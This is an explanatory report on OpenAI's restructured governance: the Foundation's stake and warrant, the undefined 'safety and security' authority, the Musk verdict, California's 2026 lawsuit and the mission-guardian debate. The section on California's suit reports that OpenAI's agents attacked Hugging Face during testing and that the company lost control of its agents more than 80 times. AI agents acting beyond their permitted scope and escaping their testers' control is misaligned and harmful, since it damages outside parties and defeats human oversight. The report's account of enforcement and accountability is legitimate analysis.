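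OpenAI never published the full details of its profit caps, and new share sales would reduce the Foundation's 26 percent stake, so nobody outside the company can calculate the real figure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have given the nonprofit more than half the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. That is plausible if AGI makes OpenAI worth many trillions of dollars, but a stake that the Foundation can use sooner also has advantages. The Foundation announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against AI's risks.

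The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That would take growth of about 16.6 percent a year. At the end of 2025 the Foundation's equity was worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

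Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would bias the SSC towards faster releases. The same concern applies to the Foundation's ordinary shares, because almost everything the Foundation can give away now depends on the share price of the company whose models it may have to hold back. A financial interest in OpenAI's success is not new, since the nonprofit would also have gained from extraordinary profits under the old caps.

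### What the public cannot see

Neither the memorandum nor the Delaware announcement defines "safety and security", the phrase that determines when OpenAI Group's directors must ignore profit and when the SSC has to approve a decision. The phrase might cover only the tests before a model's release, or it might also include how fast to train new models, how much computing power to give safety researchers, or whether to sell a model to the military.

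The memorandum states that the phrase includes all the SSC's actions and decisions, so the committee's members must consider only the mission whenever they take up a matter. This would help a committee that wanted to use its powers broadly, unless it never heard about a matter or OpenAI Group argued that the contract did not require approval.

Two documents may contain the answer, but OpenAI had not released them by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain (2026) called on it to do so. One is the contract that gives the SSC its approval right. OpenAI had to send it to California's attorney general but did not have to publish it. The other is a written resolution of September 15, 2024, in which the nonprofit's board set out the SSC's authority. The memorandum also ties the approval right to "current practice prior to the Recapitalization", which outsiders cannot check without knowing what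 that practice was.

OpenAI had also not published its agreement to provide the Foundation with staff and services, its policy on directors' conflicts of interest, or any procedure for deciding when to stop competing and help another project. Not For Private Gain also asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the SSC's contract would survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI was reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. The Foundation can refuse to give up its Class N rights, but the public cannot tell whether the SSC's approval right is equally secure, because that depends on an unpublished contract.

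## Who can enforce the mission, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's directors have legal duties to the mission, and the company has made promises about it to two attorneys general. These duties and promises matter only if someone can act on a breach. Suing over one requires standing, the right to bring a particular claim, which few people have.

| Who can act | Against whom | For what | With what result |
|---|---|---|---|
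| A state attorney general, under charity law | A nonprofit and its directors | Neglecting the charitable purpose or misusing charitable assets | Court orders, recovery of assets, removal of directors |
| A state attorney general, under consumer protection and nuisance law | Any company, nonprofit or executive | Misleading or endangering the public | Court orders, civil penalties, restitution |
| A majority of a controlling nonprofit's directors | The company it controls | Departing from the mission or breaking a contract with the nonprofit | New directors, or a court order to keep the contract |
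| PBC stockholders with large enough holdings | The PBC's directors | Failing to balance the three interests | Usually a court order |
| A donor | The nonprofit and its leaders | Breaking the conditions of a gift | Court orders, recovery of money |
| A contract partner | The other party | Breaking the contract | Performance or damages |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A company that sells shares to the public, and its executives | Misleading or incomplete disclosure | A delayed listing, corrections, penalties |

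### Why the public cannot sue

The nonprofit's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, so everyone is in some sense its beneficiary. If everyone could sue, one person might ask a court to stop a release and another to speed it up, and the nonprofit would spend its money on lawyers. American charity law therefore leaves enforcement mainly to attorneys general, who represent the public as a whole. Courts sometimes let a small, well-defined group of beneficiaries sue, such as the residents of a charitable home, but humanity is too broad a group to qualify.

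Civic groups seeking state intervention in 2025 petitioned California's attorney general rather than a judge. In the petition, which the San Francisco Foundation published, they asked him to "again protect billions of dollars", but he was free to refuse. California also lets outsiders sue over a charity in the state's name, but only with the attorney general's permission.

People can still sue over harm to themselves. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, mentions several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to users' delusions, suicides or violent crimes. Such lawsuits can make carelessness expensive, but they cannot address every case in which directors neglect the mission. For example, if directors release a model despite strong warnings and it harms no one, nobody has an injury to sue over.

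The Foundation's own directors are better placed to enforce the mission. A majority of them can replace OpenAI Group's board, or have the Foundation sue if the company ignores the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) its approval right. But nine of the eleven also sit on the board they would be acting against. A director in the minority can object, resign or alert an attorney general, but cannot use the Foundation's powers without a majority.

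Contract partners also have standing to sue, but they seldom have reason to do so to protect the mission. Microsoft, for example, can enforce its licence and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but has no evident interest in suing OpenAI for releasing a model too soon.

### A donor goes to court

Donors usually have no more right than anyone else to supervise a charity after giving it money. Elon Musk argued that his gifts to OpenAI, about $38 million, were different because they came with conditions. He claimed that they created a charitable trust, which obliges whoever accepts money for a particular charitable purpose to use it for that purpose. OpenAI's lawyers said at trial that the donations had no conditions, according to The Decoder (2026).

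Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case, and sued again in federal court on August 5. The claims that went to trial were that Altman and Brockman had broken the trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. Musk sought far more drastic remedies than the attorneys general had negotiated. He asked the court to undo OpenAI's reorganisation and remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $180 billion, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

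Musk also named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in the suit. Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him, citing the Eleventh Amendment, which limits suits against states in federal court (MLex, *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit*, 2025). In April 2025 his office, which oversees nonprofits in the state, declined to join Musk's side but continued its own review, according to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk had by then tried to buy control of OpenAI, which made it awkward for a public official to side with him.

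In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to freeze OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, but offered an early trial. OpenAI also tried to end the case before trial, arguing that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue for breach of a charitable trust. It said his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. The judge twice ruled that this was a factual dispute and left it to a jury, Daily Journal reported.

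### The verdict of May 18, 2026

After a trial of about three weeks, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They found that he knew about OpenAI's conduct before August 5, 2021, three years before he filed the federal case (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). The cut-off dates for the other counts were August 5, 2022, and November 14, 2021, The American Bazaar reported.

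The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. Michigan Public (2026) quotes her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the verdict and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

The jurors answered only the questions about timing, so their verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had breached it, or whether Microsoft had helped. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also did not reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its employees for a rival business.

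Time limits on lawsuits serve a purpose, although Musk called the outcome a technicality. Investors put billions of dollars into OpenAI after 2019 assuming its structure was lawful, and they could reasonably have objected if a donor who knew the facts had waited years to sue. The limits suit a sudden breach better than a gradual one. In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit still controlled the company and profits were capped, so a donor who sued then might have struggled to show a betrayal. A donor who waits until the betrayal is obvious may find that the period for suing began with an earlier step.

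Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, arguing that the result set a precedent for looting charities. The appeal would be difficult to win because appeals courts rarely overturn findings about what someone knew and when. No appeals court had ruled by early December. Musk's antitrust claims were left for a possible second phase of the trial. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, thought that three weeks of testimony about fierce competition in AI would not make those claims easier to prove.

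The verdict does not bind the attorneys general because they did not bring the case. California law also gives its attorney general ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, much longer than Musk had.

Even if the appeal succeeds, few people could bring a suit like Musk's. OpenAI now raises money from investors, who buy shares and attach no charitable conditions. The donors who can afford such a case may also be competitors, as Musk was, and granting everything he asked for would have crippled xAI's main rival. But his suit forced executives and former directors to testify under oath and made internal messages public, which the attorneys general's negotiations had not.

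### The balancing duty in court

OpenAI Group's and Anthropic's stockholders do not need to prove that they gave money on conditions. They can sue directors over the balancing duty, provided they own enough stock. The Delaware Code's subchapter on public benefit corporations (PBCs) sets the threshold for a private company at 2 percent of its shares, which several stockholders can reach together. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* put OpenAI's value at $850 billion in May 2026. At that price the threshold would be

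0.02 × $850 billion = $17 billion

The Foundation and Microsoft each held more than a quarter of OpenAI Group after the restructuring, so either could sue alone. Microsoft has little reason to sue directors for giving too much weight to profit. The Foundation has a duty to the mission, but it can replace the directors without going to court, and a Foundation board that is unwilling to replace them is unlikely to sue them.

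The threshold falls sharply when a company lists its shares on a national exchange. Plaintiffs then need 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. In an $850 billion company, $2 million would buy about 0.0002 percent. A coalition of civic groups could raise that much, so a listing would let people who care mainly about the mission buy enough shares to sue over it. Investors who think directors care too much about the mission can sue too. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 lowered the threshold for its shareholders.

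Even when plaintiffs meet the threshold, courts judge directors by a lenient standard. Suppose the directors of a listed PBC read a warning that a model might help criminals attack hospitals, discuss the danger with experts, and release the model anyway. If they had no conflict of interest, a court would probably uphold the decision. The plaintiffs would have a much better case if the directors had never read the warning.

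A successful lawsuit might not bring damages either. If directors without a conflict of interest fail to balance competing interests as required, Delaware law does not treat the failure as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise. The common charter clause that protects directors from paying damages can therefore apply. A court could still order the directors to reconsider or stop what they were doing, which would help if the model were not yet public.

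No court is known to have held a Delaware PBC liable for neglecting its mission. In 2025, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, legal scholars could not find a case that enforced the public benefit. The first ruling on PBC directors' duties, *Drakes Landing* in 2026, went against stockholders who thought the company had given up control for too little. Few people can sue and the standard is lenient, so the courts would probably have seen few cases even if PBC directors had behaved badly, though perhaps they have mostly behaved well.

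### How xAI left the form

A company can also end the duty by changing its legal form. Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's equivalent of a PBC. By May 2024, when Musk's first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission was under way, xAI had given up the status. The change became widely known only when CNBC reported it in August 2025.

Since 2020, a Delaware public benefit corporation has needed only an ordinary charter amendment to give up that status. If a founder controls both the board and the votes, the decision can be quick and private. Directors then no longer have a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests with the public benefit, so nobody can sue them for failing to do so.

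OpenAI Group would find it harder to give up benefit corporation status, since changing its mission statement requires the Foundation's approval and notice to California's attorney general. At Anthropic, the trustees elect most of the directors who would have to propose an amendment ending that status. A benefit corporation's duty is therefore most durable where the company also has a mission guardian, which xAI lacked.

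### What the attorneys general can do now

The attorneys general had their greatest leverage before the restructuring closed. The California Attorney General's Office had investigated OpenAI's plans for a year and a half, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Once the deal closed, OpenAI no longer faced its investors' deadlines, and undoing the deal would have meant taking shares from people who had paid for them.

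In return for giving up that leverage, Bonta obtained promises he can enforce in court. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. In a letter that May, OpenAI (2025) had reserved the right to argue over the scope of Bonta's authority and whether California or Delaware law applied, but in the memorandum it accepted that California supervises out-of-state nonprofits that do business there and agreed to the court's jurisdiction.

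The memorandum lists no penalties, so a judge who found a breach would most likely order OpenAI to comply. The nonprofit Foundation is a party to the memorandum, but OpenAI Group is not. If the company's managers withheld information from the SSC's chair, for instance, the state's most direct claim might be against the Foundation for failing to use its control over the company.

Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that the information OpenAI gave him was accurate and omitted nothing material. During the Musk trial, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of labour, philanthropic and civic groups, cited this condition and said OpenAI might have withheld important facts from Bonta. It pointed to messages between Altman and Microsoft executives that raised questions about who had chosen the board. It asked him for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before any stock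 market listing, and for a review of the Foundation's independence (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026).

If Bonta found that OpenAI had misled the state, he would have grounds to revisit his decision, though messages about possible directors do not prove that it did. A planned stock listing would strengthen his position, because a company preparing to go public has strong reasons to avoid a lawsuit over who owns its assets.

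The memorandum does not guarantee him advance notice of a listing. A listing does not by itself trigger the 21 days' notice that the Foundation must give of certain major changes.

*OpenAI Report Card* shows another limit on what Bonta can enforce. In it, critics concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". As promised, OpenAI appointed one more director who sits only on the Foundation's board, about six weeks before the deadline. It also added two directors who sit on both boards. Even if adding them defeats the agreement's purpose, it doesn't break any of the agreement's terms.

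### California's suit of November 16, 2026

When Bonta did sue the Foundation and OpenAI Group, on November 16, 2026, he relied on other laws. His office had begun a formal investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and it had served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

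The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not charity law or the memorandum. The complaint alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI had told the public that it strictly controlled such tests, but by its own account it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

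A claim under the memorandum would probably have been harder to prove than a claim of deception. The memorandum's main safety promise limits what directors may consider, so the state would have to show that they considered profit when making a safety decision. For a deception claim, the state can compare what OpenAI told the public with what happened. The state could also bring a deception claim against a company with no nonprofit and no mission.

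According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. Bonta also accused OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. In the memorandum, OpenAI had promised to give his office timely information about its operations before their regular meetings. If his account is right, he did not get the information he needed from those meetings.

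An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

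Bonta wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and to make it surrender any profits from them. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That penalty would be trivial for OpenAI. If the court instead counted a million misled users as a million violations, the same formula would give $5 billion. Court orders may matter more than the money, because a judge could require safeguards during testing, before the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) might halt a release.

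The suit names the Foundation as a defendant, although Bonta supervises it on behalf of the public and any penalty it pays would come out of money meant for charity. But suing only the company would have treated the Foundation as uninvolved, when its control of OpenAI Group is the main reason the state let the restructuring proceed.

Other states can also sue OpenAI without having an agreement with it. The Florida Attorney General's Office did so in June 2026 under consumer protection and nuisance law, and asked the court to hold Altman personally liable.

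California can also enforce SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But the developers write those frameworks, so a company can limit what the state can punish by leaving a promise out. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new framework to comply with the law, and Not For Private Gain (2026) found it weaker than the company's older Preparedness Framework. The older framework includes a commitment to halt further development when a model reaches certain critical capabilities, and it covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. The new one omits that commitment and applies mostly to models released to outsiders.

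### Disclosure before a listing

OpenAI's plan to list its shares gives the SEC a role as well. In July 2026, Bracy and her co-author, Orson Aguilar, called on the agency to "pause or condition" the listing until OpenAI had fully disclosed the risks of its governance (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, which had sent the SEC a letter. They wrote that OpenAI would be the first company controlled by a charity to go public, and objected that the SEC was proposing to ask for less disclosure from the most valuable companies.

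Their main concern was that investors might not understand the Foundation's Class N stock or its authority over "safety and security", a term that OpenAI Group's founding documents do not define. Unless investors know who can withhold a profitable model and on what grounds, they cannot easily price the chance that it will stay unreleased.

Securities regulators are more used to dealing with conflicts of interest. *OpenAI Report Card* describes a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the memorandum, while Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally held Cerebras shares. Ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine Altman's business dealings before the listing. A U.S. House committee opened its own investigation.

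The SEC checks only whether a company has told investors the truth, so OpenAI could satisfy it by disclosing that its directors have conflicts and that the mission may suffer. Disclosure could still help the mission. American companies generally have to file their material contracts when they go public, so a listing might reveal the SSC's unpublished contract. A clear warning that the Foundation may hold back profitable models would also make it harder for investors to complain later if it did. If OpenAI made false claims about its safety practices in its listing documents, investors who lost money could sue, though any damages would go to them rather than to the public.

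### The limits of public enforcement

So far, public enforcement has achieved more than private lawsuits. The attorneys general kept the nonprofit in control of OpenAI and secured a duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, while Musk's suit ended without a ruling on whether anyone had betrayed the mission. Attorneys general can demand documents before they sue, do not have to own stock, and do not compete with the companies they supervise.

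But they have limited staff, who also handle many other cases. California's complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, and OpenAI alone has reported more than 80 incidents for them to understand. The memorandum lets the state hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice. Bonta has to pay from his own budget for help in judging whether a testing environment was safe. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he has formal authority over the charity but depends on OpenAI for most of the information he would need to have real authority.

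Politics can make enforcement more or less likely. California and Delaware both elect their attorneys general, and a successor may care less about AI or more about keeping employers in the state. OpenAI's jobs and tax payments feature prominently in the memorandum, and Bonta listed the company's commitment to stay in California among his achievements. He still sued the company a year later, after an attack that had made headlines. A slow loss of independence on the Foundation's board would attract less attention, and an elected official would gain less by pursuing it.

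The state could make up for some of this at little cost by asking the Foundation to pay for technical experts throughout the year, which would take a small amendment to the memorandum. OpenAI could also publish the contract that defines the SSC's powers, so that employees and outside evaluators could recognise a breach and report it to the officials who have standing to act on it.

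## The argument that mission guardians backfire, 2026

Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic usually worry that the companies' mission guardians will be too weak. A company needs its investors, founders and staff, so the guardians may put profit ahead of the mission. In May 2026 Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, argued that guardians can also do too much. They warn of "double trouble", in which guardians harm investors and also achieve the opposite of their mission.

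The paper's main example is Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker whose independent directors fought its owner, Unilever, for more than four years. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

### The argument step by step

The argument starts from accountability. Fried and Reiter call guardians who choose their own successors "agents without principals", because neither investors nor the public the guardians serve can remove them.

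Guardians also lack incentives to do the job well. A company can pay directors in shares to encourage them to raise profits, but it has no comparable way to reward them for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure that benefit precisely. A guardian who misreads the mission or uses it to promote a personal cause may therefore go unchecked.

Guardians can therefore pursue a policy that costs investors a great deal without losing money or their seats. The investors, managers and employees they harm will then fight back. They may sell assets, rewrite the rules or leave, and the company may end up further from its mission than if the guardians had done nothing.

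Fried and Reiter describe this as a risk and accept that guardians may work well for decades. They do not claim to know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society, but they doubt that guardians at one or two companies can achieve much, since competitors without guardians would rush to take up any profitable project those companies abandoned.

The points about accountability and incentives are largely right, although attorneys general can act against OpenAI's Foundation. The claims about losses and backlash depend on evidence from two companies. At one of them, OpenAI, Altman returned days after the board dismissed him in 2023, and several safety-minded researchers later left.

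### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made it known for progressive causes. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50 percent from its peak. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an unusual 11-member board. Unilever filled two seats, one of them with the chief executive. Independent directors held the other nine and elected their own colleagues and successors. Only a majority of the independent directors could have one of them removed.

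The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever controlled the finances and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom all staff reported.

For two decades, Unilever and the board settled their disputes in private. The board says Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected.

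Their public conflict concerned Israel, where a local businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s. He also sold it in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan an end to sales in the settlements. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

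The chief executive had added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the board complained publicly that it had not agreed to this. Fried and Reiter point out that Israeli law forbids sellers from discriminating between customers by location. They argue that, in practice, the company could leave the settlements only by leaving Israel.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by permanently transferring the Israeli business to him, so he no longer needed a licence that Ben & Jerry's could refuse to renew. He would sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names, according to The D&O Diary's *ESG-Related Suit Against Unilever Based on Ben & Jerry's Board's Resolution Dismissed* (2023).

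The independent directors sued Unilever over the sale and settled that December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups and, under a later amendment, $2 million a year for at least ten years to benefit Palestinian almond farmers. In November 2024 the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of withholding payments and blocking statements about Gaza. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's. In 2025 it stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had received about $5 million a year, and said the trustees had resisted basic oversight. The foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) gives the directors' side and alleges that Unilever froze their pay and threatened to dismantle the board.

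Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, in December 2025. It kept a stake of just under 20 percent (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). Around the same time, a new nine-year term limit that counted past service disqualified Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the two company appointees.

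On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement did not let the directors sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, but that they could challenge the new eligibility rules (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Five days later, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and a plan to replace its foundation. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (*Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026) that the company had added the directors improperly. The company replied that it had followed the merger agreement.

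### How much the decision cost Unilever

Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a very short period around the announcement. They mention that the company also published disappointing financial results at about that time, but they do not separate the two effects.

The results explain most of the fall. Unilever's shares dropped 5.9 percent on July 22, 2021, three days after the announcement. That morning the company had warned that rising commodity costs would squeeze its profits. It cut its forecast for its operating margin from "slightly up" to "about flat", as Cavale (2021), in *Inflation worries overshadow Unilever's strong first half, hit shares*, reported. A fall of 6 percent in a company worth $150 billion comes to

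0.06 × $150 billion = $9 billion

That is close to Fried and Reiter's figure, and even the headline of the news article they cite for it blames commodity prices.

Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, gives larger losses of 8 percent in the first week and $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Without the drop on July 22, the first week's loss is about 2 percent, or roughly $3 billion, some or all of which the boycott may have caused. The longer period includes January 2022, when investors reacted badly to Unilever's attempt to buy the consumer health business of the drugmaker GSK. That failed bid also helps explain why Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement later that year.

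A pension fund did blame the boycott for the fall in July 2021 and sued Unilever for not disclosing the board's resolution sooner. The court dismissed the case without deciding how much of the fall the boycott had caused. According to Legal Newsline's *Parent company of Ben & Jerry's defeats class action over Israel boycott*, the judge found that Unilever's executives had no reason to expect the board to carry out its resolution against Unilever's wishes.

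By Gioino's count, the state pension funds sold almost $1 billion of Unilever's securities, less than 1 percent of the company's value. Other investors bought those securities, so the sales were not a $1 billion loss. The clearest harms to Unilever were the promises in the settlement, worth at least $25 million over ten years, the legal fees, and the years of management attention. The board's decision certainly harmed Unilever, but the evidence does not show that it cost investors $10 billion.

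### Whether the directors defeated their own mission

The claim that the decision backfired is stronger. Before 2021 the directors could wait for Zinger's licence to expire and refuse to renew it. The settlement with him permanently took away that power. The directors did get the company's English trademarks out of the Israeli business and won money for causes they supported, but sales in the settlements continued. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

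They also argue that the boycott fell outside the board's authority, because the company's historical mission concerned matters such as sustainable farming and had to be nonpartisan. But the mission statement they quote also aims to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities", so the directors had some basis for their decision, even if it was unwise.

The outcome also casts doubt on the idea that these guardians had too much power. Fried and Reiter call them fully insulated from investors, yet within four and a half years of the announcement none of the independent directors was left. Unilever controlled the chief executive, the staff and the money throughout. In spring 2025, van den Hoek still judged the board's composition "surprisingly resilient" in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*. Fried and Reiter note that the legality of the removals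 is still disputed.

Their sample is also very small. They count two failures among three companies with guardians of this kind. Even if only 30 percent of such companies eventually failed in this way, a sample of three would include at least two failures 22 percent of the time.

### The case for an override, and the reply

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's partly because the interests of Anthropic's trustees are closer to investors' interests. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's purposes include stockholders' returns, so its trustees never have to ignore profit, whereas OpenAI Group's directors must do so on safety and security. The trustees also have less power. They cannot veto a sale of the company, and in May 2026 they elected four of seven directors, or 57 percent. Those four may be too few to carry some board decisions, which could require either 61 percent of the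 directors or the consent of a particular director elected by investors.

But the main reason is the override, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". They think it will work mostly as a deterrent. Fried told Gioino that if investors really dislike the guardians' plans, "I expect the guardians will back off".

In some cases backing off would defeat the guardians' purpose. A mission guardian matters most when a dangerous product is also very profitable, which is when investors have the strongest reason to remove the guardian. Fried and Reiter reply that investors are unlikely to object strongly if humanity is really in danger, and that fear of public criticism or government action may restrain them if they do.

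That reply works for a catastrophe that investors would see coming and suffer themselves. It is weaker when most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could earn its investors $20 billion by releasing a model, with a 2 percent chance of a disaster that destroys the company and does $2 trillion of damage to outsiders. The expected losses are

- for investors, 0.02 × $500 billion = $10 billion;
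- for outsiders, 0.02 × $2 trillion = $40 billion.

Investors who consider only their stake in the company would want the release, since $20 billion is more than $10 billion. A guardian who counted everyone's losses would refuse, and the investors could then remove the guardian. Investors who also own shares in many other companies would bear some, but not all, of the wider damage.

Fried and Reiter concede that an override makes guardians more likely to do too little. Doing too little is the worse mistake if a release causes a disaster, but guardians who wreck a careful company may leave AI development to careless ones.

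Anthropic's override is hard to use, which limits both its benefits and its dangers. One route once required 85 percent of the general vote, of which the seven co-founders now hold 50.1 percent. Fried and Reiter had expected a listing to weaken the founders' ability to block an override.

### Companies that foundations control

Fried and Reiter say that guardians had overridden investors at only one company before OpenAI and Anthropic. That count depends on a narrow definition. Self-appointing foundations have for decades controlled the brewer Carlsberg, the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and other Danish companies with outside shareholders. Fried and Reiter exclude these companies because the foundations need profits to pay for their charitable work, so their missions seldom conflict sharply with investors' interests. They also exclude Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which have no conventional outside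 investors.

The distinction is reasonable, but the Danish companies still show that self-appointed owners can do well. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose, 2004) found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse than others. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen and three colleagues, 2018) found that such companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. Purpose, an organisation that promotes this kind of ownership, cites research by Thomsen showing that these companies have about a 60 percent chance of surviving 40 years, compared with 10 percent for other companies.

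Part of that gap may arise because founders tend to give foundations businesses that are already successful. A foundation can also refuse every takeover, so its company is less likely to disappear in a merger, whether or not a merger would have been better.

The foundations also differ from one another. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen studied more than 100 foundation-owned Danish companies and found that companies did better when the foundation was more distant from their managers, for example because the two had separate boards. This is a reason for concern about OpenAI, whose two boards overlap heavily.

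The Novo Nordisk Foundation showed in 2025 that a guardian can replace a board and make the change last. It held about 28 percent of Novo Nordisk's shares and 77 percent of the votes. The company had lost more than half its market value since mid-2024 as competitors gained ground in obesity drugs. The directors proposed renewing the board gradually, but the Foundation wanted faster and wider change. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors said they would leave. The next month shareholders elected the Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to lead the company's board as well.

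OpenAI's directors also had the legal power to make their decision in 2023, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation had a much easier task. It wanted to restore the company's value, which also served the other shareholders, and the departing directors could not take the company's patents and factories to a competitor.

The trust that controls the American chocolate maker Hershey had less success in 2002. The trust supports a school for children in need and held about 31 percent of the company's shares and 77 percent of the votes. In July news broke that the trustees planned to sell the company to diversify the trust's investments, and the share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30. The town of Hershey protested, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, obtained an injunction. In September the trustees turned down $12.5 billion from the chewing gum maker Wrigley and abandoned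 the sale, and the shares fell to $65.

Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008) that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust. They adjusted for general stock market movements, so this loss is better documented than Unilever's. It occurred at a company where, according to Fried and Reiter, the guardian's interests were closely aligned with investors'. The case also shows that an attorney general may protect a town's voters instead of a charity's intended beneficiaries.

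| Mission guardian | Share of the company | Directors it chooses | What profit does for the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's independent directors, until 2025 | None | Nine of 11 | Supports the company's donations |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025 | About 28% | A majority | Pays for research and other grants |
| Hershey Trust, 2002 | About 31% | All | Pays for a school |
| OpenAI Foundation, October 2025 | 26% | All | Pays for grants, but the mission may require giving it up |
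| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | A majority | Finances the company, but the mission may require giving it up |

The most important difference between the foundations and the guardians at Ben & Jerry's is the foundations' large economic stake. If a decision reduces a company's value by $10 billion, a foundation with 28 percent of the shares loses $2.8 billion that it could have given away. The directors of Ben & Jerry's lost nothing when Unilever's shares fell, and Anthropic's trustees would lose nothing if Anthropic's fell.

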